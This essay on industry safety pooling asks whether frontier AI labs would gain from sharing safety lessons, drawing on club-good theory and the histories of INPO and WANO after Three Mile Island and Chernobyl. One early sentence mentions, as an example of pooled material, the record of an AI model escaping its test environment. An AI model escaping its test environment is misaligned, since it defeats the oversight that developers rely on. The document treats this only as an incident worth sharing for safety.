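# Why leading AI labs may gain least from pooled safety knowledge

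## The argument and a worked example

Companies that operate dangerous technology sometimes share lessons, methods, incident records and warnings about running it safely. This shared material is their pooled safety knowledge. They may share it through a common body, where each member reports its accidents and near misses and receives the other members' reports.

The usual example is nuclear power. US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and operators worldwide followed with the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. Writers on AI often cite INPO as a model. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) uses it as an example of industry self-regulation, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks information and incident sharing second in importance among its proposals.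 An AI pool might hold tests for dangerous abilities, warnings about new ways around safeguards, or the record of a model that escaped its test environment.

The natural members of a pool of safety knowledge would be the frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Whether they have reason to join depends on what they would gain, and arguably they would gain little.

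### The argument

Call a firm a leader if it is among those that know most about safe operation at the current technical level, and a laggard if it knows markedly less. (Neither word is a judgement of the firm's intentions.) The argument then runs:

1. Weaker nuclear operators learned the most from their industry's pool.
2. The strongest operators took part anyway, because an accident at any plant would have hurt them all.
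3. Frontier labs already hold most of the existing knowledge about AI safety.
4. A firm learns nothing from a lesson it already has.

Conclusion: a pool of AI safety knowledge gives frontier labs little, unless it offers them something besides lessons.

The premises about nuclear power show how a pool can hold together when its best members learn little from it. The leaders benefited from safety at other operators' plants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that US operators after Three Mile Island saw themselves as "hostages of each other" because they all depended on one collective reputation. This is shared fate, in which one firm's accident brings losses, lost trust or new rules to its whole industry. Unless AI labs share a fate to the same degree, the pool has to offer the leaders some other reason to join besides the lessons.

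Readers may accept the premise about what labs know too quickly. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, assumes that frontier developers are best placed to come up with new safety practices, because they employ many of the field's top researchers and no other research institution is as well funded. That assumption is about talent and money and does not establish who knows what. Outsiders would find this hard to check because labs may not publish their safety research consistently, as the forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* warns.

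The claim that "frontier labs hold most of the knowledge" is also ambiguous. It could be true of the labs as a group while each of them lacks much of what the others know. The argument depends on a stronger claim, that a leader already knows what the other members would bring. Knowledge distributed this way is nested, meaning that the leader knows whatever the weaker firms know. The alternative is scattered knowledge, where each firm knows things the others do not. *AI Security Priorities* hints at scattered knowledge when it describes AI failure modes and operational lessons as "currently learned in isolation and shared inconsistently, if at all", though firms that learn in isolation may all learn the same things.

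### Club goods and public goods

The economic distinction between public and private goods helps make the argument precise. A public good is a benefit that nobody can be kept from using. National defence is the standard example, because an army that protects a region protects everyone who lives there, including those who pay nothing for it. A private good, such as a sandwich, goes to one person and leaves none for anyone else.

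Most shared goods fall somewhere between, and in 1965 the economist James Buchanan worked out a theory for them. A club good is a benefit that members can share and from which they can exclude outsiders. The Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) explains the theory with a swimming pool. A bigger pool costs more to build and maintain. More members bring down the cost for each, but beyond some number they get in each other's way. The club therefore has to choose the size of the pool and the number of members together, because each choice depends on the other.

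A safety method that a lab publishes is a public good, while a lesson shared only within a members' body is a club good. Lessons do not wear out with use, so a new member does not crowd the existing ones. However, the new member may be a competitor, or may pass what it hears to one. Leakage cost is what a firm loses when shared knowledge helps a competitor, and it limits membership in a club of rivals much as crowding does in a swimming club.

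If the pooled lessons prevent accidents, the industry's reputation improves, and every firm benefits whether or not it belongs to the pool. A leading firm could in principle stay out, learn nothing new, and still get this benefit.

### A firm's net gain

Whether a given firm should join comes down to four quantities:

G = V + S − C − F

- G is the firm's net gain from joining.
- V is the value of the lessons in the pool that are new to the firm.
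- S is the loss it can expect to avoid because other firms have fewer accidents.
- C is its leakage cost.
- F is what it pays in fees, including staff time.

To calculate S, a firm adds up the drops in each of the other firms' yearly chance of an accident, then multiplies the total by L, the amount that one such accident at another firm would cost it. Two firms in the same pool can have very different values of S because their values of L differ.

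OpenAI discussed similar ideas without the algebra in a summary of the 2019 paper on cooperation. It argued that companies have a stronger incentive to cooperate when the mutual benefits of safe development are higher ("shared upside") and when they expect less harm from cooperating while others do not ("low exposure").

A model in *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), by the innovation researcher Eric von Hippel, shows most clearly how V and C pull against each other. Engineers at competing firms often swap trade secrets informally, and von Hippel asked when this makes sense. Suppose a piece of know-how is worth R to a firm that has it, plus an extra ΔR for as long as its rival lacks it. Two firms each start with one piece that the other lacks. If they trade, each gains a piece but loses exclusivity on its own, and ends up with 2R. If neither shares, each keeps R + ΔR. If only one shares,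 it is left with R while the other gets 2R + ΔR. When R is larger than ΔR, this is a prisoner's dilemma (a situation in which each side is tempted to cheat although both do better by cooperating), and firms benefit from a long-run policy of trading. When ΔR is larger, both firms do better by not sharing.

If the laggard instead starts with nothing to offer, the leader gets R + ΔR by keeping quiet and R by sharing. It therefore loses by sharing whenever ΔR is above zero. In a two-firm trade with nested knowledge, even a trivial leakage cost keeps the leader from sharing unless it is offered something else.

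The companies that von Hippel interviewed seem to have reasoned this way. He asked managers at eleven US steel minimills (plants that melt scrap) whether they traded proprietary know-how. Ten did so routinely, sometimes with direct competitors, and insisted on getting something back. Bayou Steel said that how much it exchanged depended on "what the other guy knows". The eleventh firm, Quanex, did not trade at all. One reason it gave was that it had nothing to learn from the others, which is the position frontier labs are in, according to the argument. Some of the other interviewees disputed this, and Quanex also said that its real competitors were specialty steel makers, among whom secrecy was normal. A firm has to rely on what it believes its rivals know, because it usually decides whether to trade before seeing any of their knowledge.

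Two of his remarks are relevant to the comparison with nuclear power. He observed that electric and gas utilities appeared to share know-how extensively, and he attributed this to their serving different regions, which made ΔR about zero. Frontier labs, by contrast, sell to the same customers. But he also said that rivals may gain from spreading what they know about safety hazards, such as the dangers of dioxin in the chemical industry.

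### One hundred lessons

This example assumes that there are five firms and 100 possible lessons about safe operation, and that every lesson is equally valuable, although real lessons differ in value. The numbers here and in the shared-fate calculation below are illustrative.

In the scattered version, each firm knows 30 random lessons, chosen independently of what the others know. The chance that any one firm lacks a given lesson is 0.7, so the chance that all five lack it is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 0.17. The pool therefore holds about 83 lessons on average, and each firm gains about 53 beyond the 30 it already knows.

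In the nested version, the leader knows 80 lessons and the others know 40, 30, 20 and 10, with each firm's set contained in the next larger one. The pool holds only the 80 lessons the leader already knows, so the leader gains none, while the smallest firm gains 70.

If one firm stays out in the scattered version, the other four still pool about 76 lessons and gain about 46 each, whichever firm it is. If the leader stays out in the nested version, the pool shrinks to 40 lessons. The firm that already knows all 40 then gains nothing and has the same reason to leave that the leader had. If it leaves, the pool falls to 30 and the next firm is in the same position. If membership brings any fee or loss from leakage, however small, and no other benefit, firms keep leaving until only one remains, with its own ten lessons.

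The firms are equal in one version and very unequal in the other, and the two versions also differ in how the firms' lessons overlap. To separate these effects, we can give the five firms 80, 40, 30, 20 and 10 lessons again, but at random instead of nested. The pool now holds about 94 lessons, so even the leader gains 14.

| What the firms know | Lessons in the pool | Gain of the best-informed firm | Gain of the least-informed firm |
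| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 each, scattered | 83 | 53 | 53 |
| The same, after one firm leaves | 76 | 46 | 46 |
| 80, 40, 30, 20, 10, nested | 80 | 0 | 70 |
| The same, without the leader | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| 80, 40, 30, 20, 10, scattered | 94 | 14 | 84 |
| The same, without the leader | 70 | 30 | 60 |

So being far ahead shrinks a leader's gain, and it takes nesting to bring the gain to zero. (Equality is no protection either: five firms that all know the same 30 lessons gain nothing from each other.)

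The premise that frontier labs hold most of the knowledge could refer to each lab or to all of them together, and the example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose three labs each know a random 42 of the 100 lessons. Together they know about 80, which is most of them, yet each lab would gain about 38 lessons from the other two. On these numbers, a pool among leaders could be well worth joining even if laggards had nothing to add.

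### An experiment with unequal partners

*When Goliath Shares with David* (Ganglmair and Holcomb, 2026) provides some laboratory evidence on what people do when one side starts with all the knowledge. In the game it analyses, player A starts with a stock of ideas and decides whether to reveal it to player B. If A does, B has a 90% chance of coming up with a new idea and, if successful, decides whether to share it. The players continue taking turns until one fails to produce an idea or keeps one back. Each player's earnings depend partly on how many ideas they have and partly on their lead over the other, with a weight of 3/8 on the lead. That weight is the leakage cost, which is what A puts at risk by sharing.

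With these settings, and with each further idea worth three quarters of the one before, the theory implies that A should open the exchange if its head start is at most 2.67 ideas and keep quiet if it is larger. Once the exchange is under way, the head start no longer matters, because A has already given it up.

The subjects were 118 students at the University of Texas at Dallas. When A had three ideas and B had two, A opened the exchange 94.7% of the time. When A had three and B had none, the rate fell to 64.4%. With a gap of two ideas, which is under the threshold, the rate was 79.3%, about the same as the 79.6% with a gap of one. After the first move, the size of the original gap did not predict who would stop sharing.

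This supports the argument's basic mechanism, that a big enough head start discourages the better-informed side from sharing. But the mechanism has limits: theory predicted that every A in the widest-gap condition would stay silent, and nearly two thirds of them shared. The evidence is also fairly thin. The most conservative test of the difference, which allows for the small number of separate groups of players, gives a p-value of 0.056. And students playing in pairs for about $20 are in a very different situation from companies deciding whether to join a body with many members.

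The hundred lessons include only what firms know today, but in the game, A's only reason to share is that player B, who starts with nothing, can produce new ideas. If each of the four laggards found two new lessons a year that the leader would otherwise have missed, a leader that gained nothing on the day it joined would gain eight lessons a year afterwards. Laggards may well produce such lessons even if their research is weaker, because accidents and near misses happen wherever a system is in use.

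### Adding shared fate

So far S has been zero. Now suppose the pool lets each of the other four firms cut its yearly risk of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. That means 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 fewer accidents a year, or one fewer every 25 years on average. If each accident would cost the leader $10 billion in lost business, lost trust and new rules, the leader gains 0.04 × $10 billion = $0.4 billion a year. With nested knowledge this is its entire gain, so it should join if leakage cost and fees total less than $0.4 billion a year.

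The leader should count only the part of the reduction that depends on its joining. If the other four could achieve half the reduction without it, that part is $0.2 billion. The leader should also compare joining with publishing its lessons, which would reach firms outside the club too. Publishing has no fees, but the leader would give up control over who benefits, so the leakage cost is likely to be higher.

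A small firm that stood to lose $0.5 billion from an accident elsewhere would value the same reduction at only $20 million a year. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) described this situation in military alliances. They imagined two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, with a common enemy. Each would buy some defence if it were alone, but in an alliance each also benefits from what the other buys, so each buys less. Once Big Atlantis provides more than Little Atlantis would ever have bought for itself, Little Atlantis has no reason to buy any. In the simplest form of the model, Big Atlantis ends up paying for everything. Total spending is also too low, because Big Atlantis doesn't consider how much its spending benefits its ally.

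Their data on NATO fitted this reasonably well. Among the 14 members they compared, using 1964 national income figures, larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence (a rank correlation of 0.49). The United States spent 9.0% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7%, partly because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola, which gave its army a use that did not benefit its allies. Half a century later, Zeckhauser (2015), in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, called the heavy American contribution "the natural order" for such an alliance.

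On this account, it is unsurprising that a leader gives lessons away and gets none back, because the leader corresponds to Big Atlantis. But "big" in the theory means that a member places a high value on the common good, and the firm that knows most about safety is not necessarily the one with the most to lose from someone else's accident. Olson and Zeckhauser themselves noted another weakness in the analogy. A country loses when an ally falls to the enemy, whereas a firm's competitors benefit when it goes bankrupt. Both situations apply to frontier labs, which may suffer together if the public or governments turn against AI but also compete for the same customers. If an accident at one lab mainly sent its customers to another, L would be far below $10 billion for the lab that gained them, and could even be negative.

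Much of the argument therefore depends on how large L is for AI, and L can change. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) attributes the success of nuclear self-regulation to peer pressure, fragile public trust and a standing threat of government action, and suggests that the same features could be emphasized in frontier AI. A proposal in Lawfare would go further and create shared fate by law. If one frontier firm caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other firms in the industry would have to cover the rest. Each lab would then have a financial stake in the others' safety, however the public reacted to the accident.

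A leader might also want things from a pool that neither V nor S includes. According to E-International Relations, critics of the alliance theory have argued that large members get influence in return for what they spend, and a lab that supplied most of the lessons could expect a large say in any standards built on them. Common rules may also be valuable in themselves. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the researcher Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may support regulation because shared constraints ease the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. A leader that wanted to slow down only if its rivals did too could find such rules worth the fee, even if it had supplied every lesson in the pool.

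## American nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island

The argument assumes that weaker American nuclear operators learned the most from INPO, and that stronger ones took part because an accident anywhere would have hurt them. The second premise has much better support than the first.

### What the industry failed to share

The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, began on 28 March 1979 when a relief valve in the reactor's cooling system opened under rising pressure, as designed, but then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators did not realise this because a light in the control room showed only that a signal to close had been sent. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators thought the system was overfilling and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Water no longer covered much of the core, which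 was severely damaged. According to the official inquiry, the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979), the pumps would have prevented this damage even with the valve stuck open if the operators had left them alone.

By the commission's count, relief valves had already stuck open nine times at plants with reactors from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. (The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* gives the number as eleven.) The manufacturer did not tell its customers about these failures or highlight the problem in its own training programme.

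One of these cases closely resembled the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps, as the Three Mile Island operators later did. Nothing serious followed, because the reactor was running at only 9% power and staff closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

At least four people saw the danger before the accident. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, asked for more precise instructions to operators 13 months beforehand, but the request got lost inside the company. In January 1978, an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake, but the agency did not notify utilities. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large utility, sent Babcock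 & Wilcox a similar analysis in April 1978. The company took nine months to reply and never told its other customers. An NRC inspector tried for about five months to raise the matter within the agency, then went directly to two of the commissioners and met with them a week before the accident.

Three Mile Island might not have used a warning even if one had arrived. Reports from other plants went first to analysts without nuclear backgrounds, and the summaries took months to reach the training department, which held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience. A relief valve had also stuck open at Three Mile Island a year before the accident, and in response the plant installed the light that later misled the operators.

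A manufacturer, a regulator, a utility and a plant each held part of the lesson, and no leading operator had all of it. Circulating the reports would not have been enough. The Kemeny Commission noted that an NRC publication described the Davis-Besse incident as a valve malfunction and did not mention that the operators had interrupted the pumps. A utility that read it carefully could have checked its valves and still not learned what the operators had done. The commission also found that companies often had a strong financial reason not to report problems to the NRC, because a report might bring stricter rules. Reporting to a private body of fellow operators probably carries less of that risk.

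### How INPO turns an event into a lesson

INPO is a non-profit body that the utilities pay for, with a board made up of their chief executives. It has about 300 staff and another 60 on loan from the industry. Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, interviewed the executive who leads its work with nuclear operators, and his account gives the main steps:

1. Plants send INPO reports of events, such as equipment failures and human errors, along with data on how their components and systems are performing. For about the past three years, all of them have reported the same data, so INPO can compare one with another.
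2. INPO screens the events for patterns. Software now uses AI to tag each one by keyword, which helps staff to spot trends across plants.
3. Staff write reports on events that others should know about, whether a single serious one or a run of similar ones. The reports include recommendations for plants to act on.
4. INPO checks what plants do, through continuous monitoring and through site visits called peer reviews. If it finds a large enough gap, it writes up an "area for improvement" with the causes, then works with the plant to make sure that it takes the right actions.

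If this system had existed in 1977, Davis-Besse would have reported the stuck valve and, if its staff were candid, that the operators had interfered with the pumps. INPO could have connected the report to the other stuck valves and recognised that the operators' response was the dangerous part. It could then have recommended new training at every plant with a similar reactor, and a later peer review could have checked whether the plants had done the training.

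Members also agree to implement INPO's standards and to help other members do so, according to INPO's *New Nuclear*. A panel of five, three of them from outside the utilities, must reaccredit training programmes every six years. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes that insurers use INPO's ratings to set premiums and investors use them to judge utility shares. The academy contrasts INPO with WANO, the worldwide body, which it describes as mainly sharing information.

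The system still failed at least once, again at Davis-Besse. In 2002 staff at the plant found that boric acid deposited by leaking cooling water had eaten a cavity into the reactor's metal lid. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, calls this the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island. An NRC task force concluded that the plant, the industry and the NRC itself had failed to review relevant operating experience adequately.

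The staff at Davis-Besse had information from the industry about boric acid. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the plant's owner concluded the staff had not applied it correctly. They knew that the parts in question would eventually crack, but because their plant was relatively new, they expected older plants to have the problem first. Pooling safety knowledge makes that attitude more tempting, because members expect a warning from other plants.

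### Whether weaker utilities gained most

INPO gives weaker plants more attention. It sorts plants into four monitoring categories, and just under 70% are in the one with the least engagement, so the most intensive help goes to a minority. This makes it plausible that weaker utilities learned more, but the extra attention doesn't prove that they did.

In an MIT master's thesis, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, Khan (1998) tried to estimate INPO's effect by building a computer simulation of how information flows through the industry and how INPO handles it. She linked it to an existing model of a nuclear utility to see how learning through INPO would change the utility's performance. The results showed fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at maximum output, according to Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

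The simulation's results follow from its assumptions about how utilities learn. If those assumptions are realistic, the results give a reason to expect that INPO improved output, but they do not measure what INPO did. Neither the thesis's abstract nor Camacho's summary compares weak utilities with strong ones, so the thesis offers little evidence about which utilities gained most.

The industry's performance indicators do come from real plants. The most familiar is the capacity factor, which is the electricity a plant produces as a percentage of the most it could produce. Nuclear News, the magazine of the American Nuclear Society, has tracked the median reactor over three-year periods:

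| Period | Median capacity factor (%) |
| --- | --- |
| 1977–79 | 63.8 |
| 1980–82 | 59.6 |
| 1983–85 | 60.6 |
| 1986–88 | 67.3 |
| 1989–91 | 70.8 |
| 1992–94 | 77.0 |
| 1995–97 | 83.1 |
| 1998–2000 | 87.8 |
| 2016–18 | 91.0 |

Safety indicators improved too. In 1980 the median plant had 7.3 unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by 2000 it had none, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020). The institute is the industry's association, but many of its figures come from the NRC. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents both fell to about a seventh of their 1980s levels.

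These medians and totals, though, would look the same whether weak plants caught up or every plant improved equally. Data on the spread between plants are patchier. The share of plants with a capacity factor of 70% or better rose from 19% in 1980 to 70% in 1997, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Performance* (1998). But ten reactors produced no electricity in 1997, so 18 years after INPO's founding the industry still had some plants performing far below the rest.

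Fewer reactors had low capacity factors in later years. Gallier (2020), in *U.S. nuclear capacity factors*, writes that the magazine's early surveys treated a factor above 70% as excellent and one below 50% as poor. By 2017–19, all but two operating reactors were above 70%. More recent figures from NukeWorker, an unofficial dashboard, put the least-used reactor at about 71% over the past year and the most-used at about 100%, with 60 of 94 above 90%.

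The worst plants today run about as well as the good ones did in 1980. For several reasons, this doesn't show that weak plants gained the most.

One is that capacity factors have a ceiling near 100%. A plant that started at 80% could gain only about 20 points, however much it learned, while one that started at 40% could gain 60. The gap would have closed even if strong and weak plants had learned equally useful things. Also, the plants are not all the same ones. More than 40 entered service between 1980 and 1998, and others have closed. If the worst plants close, the bottom of the distribution rises without anybody learning anything. (The Nuclear Energy Institute checked this for the NRC's indicators since 2000 and found that leaving out the closed plants made little difference. Its check does not cover the previous 20 years, when most of the improvement took place.)

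INPO's own index combines indicators of safety and reliability. The Nuclear Energy Institute reports that plants in the lower quartile now score higher than the median plant did in 2006. The weaker plants have therefore improved, but not necessarily more than the others. For example, if the lower quartile had been at 80 and the median at 88, and every plant had gained 10 points, the lower quartile would now be at 90, above the old median but still 8 points below the new one.

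The evidence therefore shows that performance generally rose, including at weaker plants. To test whether weaker plants learned more than stronger ones, a researcher could rank the utilities by their performance over several years before INPO existed and follow the same ones afterwards. A single year would not be enough, because a plant that comes last in one year has often just had bad luck and would improve anyway. Counting how often each plant repeated a mistake that INPO had already warned about would be better still, because it would measure learning much more directly than output does.

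### Other causes of the rise in output

It is also hard to tell how much of the general rise INPO caused. According to INPO, every company licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has been a member continuously, so there are no American non-members to compare with. The NRC also tightened its regulation in the same years, so even a sharp change after 1979 could have had either cause.

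The median capacity factor fell by about four points after INPO's founding and did not pass its earlier level until 1986–88. This isn't strong evidence against INPO, because plants had to make modifications after the accident and new habits take time. But the timing of INPO's founding doesn't support the claim that it caused the later rise.

Some of the rise came from running reactors for longer between refuellings. After the accident, operators extended the planned interval from about 12 months to about 18. With an illustrative refuelling time of 60 days, this change alone raises the share of time that a reactor can run from 86% to 90%. The Nuclear Energy Institute reports that the average refuelling time has also fallen by about two-thirds since the 1990s. Cutting it from 60 days to 20 would raise the share again, to about 96%. INPO may have helped utilities learn how to do this, but a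 company that wants to sell more electricity has an obvious reason to work it out for itself.

Ownership may matter too. A company with many reactors can spread good practice among them without help from an industry body. Exelon owned six of the ten best reactors in the table for 2010–12 published by Nuclear News (2013). The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, by then also owned by Exelon, ranked fifteenth in the country.

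INPO's influence is more plausible for unplanned shutdowns, which fell by a factor of six between the late 1980s and 2019. The Nuclear Energy Institute attributes part of this drop to INPO's work on single points of vulnerability, where one failure can shut down the reactor. But it also credits the industry's overall improvement to the utilities' own safety culture, the NRC's oversight and new methods for concentrating on the biggest risks. It does not estimate how much each contributed.

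The United States has had no accident like Three Mile Island since 1979. The Kemeny Commission noted that American plants had run for a little over 400 reactor-years before the accident, and that studies of the risk implied that such an accident should have been expected in that time. American plants have since run for roughly 4,400 more reactor-years, which at the old rate would have meant about 11 accidents. A rate based on one accident is very uncertain, but even if the true rate had been only a quarter as high, the chance of seeing none since would be about 6%. So the risk almost certainly fell, although this calculation can't show how much of the fall was due to INPO rather than the NRC, better equipment or more experienced operators.

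### Why strong utilities joined

The title of Rees's book on nuclear safety after Three Mile Island, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gives the best-known explanation. Rees treats INPO as a surprising success of self-regulation. He calls the system "communitarian regulation" and examines two forces in it, a shared industrial morality and pressure from the rest of the community. Both affect strong utilities as well as weak ones. A utility that depends on the whole industry's reputation has a reason to press others to improve, and it can hardly do that from outside the body that sets the standards.

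INPO still gives much the same reason for membership. Its *Member Services* describes an industry "where the reputation of one affects the reputation of many". INPO's leaders told Gallier that it helps foreign operators largely to reduce the risk that their poor performance poses to other plants. There is good evidence for this concern. As Camacho notes, the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan stopped what many had expected to be a nuclear revival in the United States and spurred Germany to give up nuclear power altogether.

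Shared fate is hard to quantify. The Kemeny Commission's middle estimate of the accident's cost was $1.43 billion, including $966 million for replacement electricity. The estimate covers the accident at the damaged plant but not what other utilities lost through new rules, delays and public opposition, which is the loss that matters to a strong utility deciding whether to join.

Besides their shared fate, utilities had a financial reason to pool safety knowledge. According to INPO, even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. At that price, the median plant's 7.3 shutdowns in 1980 would cost $73 million. A plant that already had very few would save much less, so this benefit is largest for weak plants. But few plants in 1980 were strong by later standards, as only 6% had a capacity factor of 80% or more. A utility could therefore be among the best in the country and still have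 a lot to gain. This differs importantly from the nested example, in which the leader gains nothing.

Regulation gave the utilities another reason to police themselves, since they could expect much closer government supervision if they did not. The Kemeny Commission wanted to abolish the NRC's five-member structure and rebuild the agency, and it also suggested that INPO might be suitable to set standards and evaluate plants, as Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) recounts. INPO has since taken over part of the regulator's work. Its accreditation programme is the only independent means that the NRC recognises for meeting the agency's training requirements. Camacho reports that the NRC's chair has also used the strength of the industry's safety culture to justify a plan for fewer inspections.

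If insurers charge less for plants with good INPO ratings, the discount most benefits utilities that expect a good rating. They can save money through membership even if they learn nothing new. Of INPO's benefits, this is the most clearly attractive to a leading utility, and non-members can't get it. However, the size of the discount is unclear, so it may not matter much.

The timing suggests that shared fate and fear of regulation were the utilities' first motives. They founded INPO in the year of the accident, before it had ratings for insurers to use or a record of making plants more reliable. The balance of motives may be different now. A top plant has few shutdowns left to avoid, yet no licence holder has quit INPO. Shared fate alone might not keep a top plant's owner from leaving, because non-members benefit from safer plants too. Accreditation and insurance give the owner reasons to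 stay that depend on its own membership.

All these benefits had only a small leakage cost to outweigh, since utilities, as von Hippel observed, serve different regions.

### What strong plants learned from weak ones

Leading plants probably learned from weaker plants' failures, so even the nuclear industry was probably not a case of nested knowledge. Davis-Besse's operators made the crucial mistake in 1977, and any operator of a similar reactor, however competent, could have learned from it. The incident showed what happens when a particular valve fails and the instruments mislead people. A well-run plant may never find that out for itself because it has fewer failures.

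INPO sends every plant reports on events at other plants to spread this kind of knowledge. Strong operators have also visited the sites of failures. In 2022, the chief nuclear officers of American and Canadian utilities went to Fukushima Daiichi as part of a forum that INPO held with its Japanese counterpart.

After a nuclear accident, people in other countries tend to reply that they don't build or operate their reactors that way, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. This is a common way of refusing to learn from others, though the reply is sometimes correct. Western reactors differed from the one at Chernobyl in ways that made the same accident much less likely. The academy still found lessons in Chernobyl for safer designs, including the need to give operators accurate information and to act on minor incidents that point to larger ones.

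The cases show that strong plants can learn from weaker ones, but not how much they learn. Nobody seems to have measured this for strong American plants.

### The reactor start-ups of 2026

New reactor companies have recently tested INPO's appeal. In 2025 the US Department of Energy began a pilot programme to bring at least three test reactors to criticality, the point at which a nuclear reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026. The companies had to use their own money and needed the department's authorisation but no NRC licence, according to ANS's *DOE fast tracks test reactor projects* (2025).

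By April 2026, only one of the nine companies in the programme, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Camacho asked all nine about their plans. Oklo hoped to join as early as 2026. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy indicated that they might join. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy replied but did not say whether they would, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics did not reply.

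Aalo gave the fullest explanation. An adviser to the company said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework before knowing how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors, and that adapting the framework to smaller reactors needed careful thought. Aalo would meanwhile keep using INPO's best practices. This makes sense for the company because it can get some of the benefit without the obligations.

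Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said that businesses question anything that does not contribute directly to their profits, and that newcomers who have not seen INPO improve reliability are more likely to regard it as red tape. Competition is another obstacle. INPO has been drawing up confidentiality agreements with some developers because those companies want to protect their designs. Unlike utilities in separate regions, they may compete for the same customers and investors.

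In reply, INPO's executive vice president, Jeff Place, warned of a risk to the whole industry if the nuclear community did not come together. He also argued that cooperation lowers costs, and said that INPO had invited newcomers to join a committee where they could influence how it supports them. Place conceded that INPO had developed around large conventional reactors. But it has worked with a very different type in China, and he had earlier told Gallier that much of the equipment outside the reactor is similar in new plants, as is the potential for human error.

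The supplier programme already had 11 reactor vendors in April, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies. The pilot companies were unusual among the newcomers, and INPO had not decided what to do about them. In January, Place said that INPO's role in the pilot was "less clear" and that it would talk further with the owners once their reactors went commercial.

New reactor developers did not wait for INPO. Antares, Valar and Aalo reached criticality by the July deadline, according to ANS's *Developers, officials talk advanced reactor outlook with NRC*. Oklo's Groves test reactor also went critical during the year, according to World Nuclear News' *Oklo plans isotope facility under US Launch Pad initiative* (2026). None of these four companies was in the supplier programme in April. Five new reactor designs went critical between June and early November, according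 to POWER Magazine's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026).

TerraPower, which was not in the pilot, is the only prominent company to have joined since April. INPO accepted it as an operating member on 21 July, a step up from the supplier programme it already belonged to. TerraPower's *CEO Statement* (2026) says it is the first advanced nuclear company to become an operating member. No pilot company is known to have joined since.

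The new developers' reluctance to join INPO doesn't fit the simplest version of the argument. Most of them have never built a reactor, so they should have the most to learn and be the keenest to join. Their reluctance shows that laggards can also gain little on balance. INPO's lessons about large plants may be less useful to them, and better reliability matters little for a test reactor that sells no electricity. Some of the pilot reactors are tiny. Terrestrial Energy's will produce 200 watts of heat, according to DOE's *Reactor Pilot Program Update*, while TerraPower's first plant is meant to supply 345 megawatts of electricity.

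Start-ups and established utilities are also unequally exposed to each other's accidents. An accident at a start-up could reduce the value of every large plant in the country, while a start-up with no operating plants has less to lose from an accident at another company's, though it could still lose its investors. The established utilities therefore have more reason to want start-ups in INPO than the start-ups have to join.

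TerraPower also has a practical reason to join INPO that the pilot companies lack. It has an NRC construction permit and plans to apply by March 2028 for an operating licence under rules that would require it to meet the NRC's training standards. INPO's accreditation is the recognised way to do that. The pilot companies have not needed such a licence so far. If they apply for one when they build commercial plants, they will have the same reason to join, whatever they think of INPO's lessons.

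## Nuclear operators worldwide after Chernobyl and Fukushima

WANO, the worldwide body, has a much more varied membership than INPO. From the start it included operators of the Soviet reactor type that exploded at Chernobyl, Ukraine, in April 1986. The 2011 accident at Fukushima, Japan, raised the question of whether operators can judge how much they have to learn.

### Why Western operators joined

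No Western company used the Chernobyl reactor design, so Western operators could expect few technical lessons from pooling knowledge with operators that did. Their main motive was the one WANO gives for its founding: Chernobyl made it clear that an event at one plant affected every plant.

Nearly all of the 150 or so organisations running nuclear plants in 31 countries sent representatives to Moscow in May 1989 to sign the charter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*, the new body was meant to improve the industry's public image as well as prevent accidents. Lord Marshall, the head of Britain's state electricity generator, told the meeting: "It is sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us". The risk of helping competitors by sharing knowledge was hardly an obstacle, since a Soviet power station did not compete with a British or American one.

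Soviet operators had far more to learn. Their industry had developed in technical isolation from the rest of the world, and its plants had little contact even with one another, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. An event at the Leningrad plant in 1975 and observations at Ignalina, in Lithuania, in 1983 had pointed to faults in the Chernobyl reactor's design. International investigators quoted by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences concluded that designers, operators and regulators had essentially ignored this information.

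### What the early visits taught

One of WANO's first aims was for staff from every Soviet plant to visit the West and for Western staff to visit every Soviet plant. It achieved this within two years, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*, and many plants went on to form lasting partnerships.

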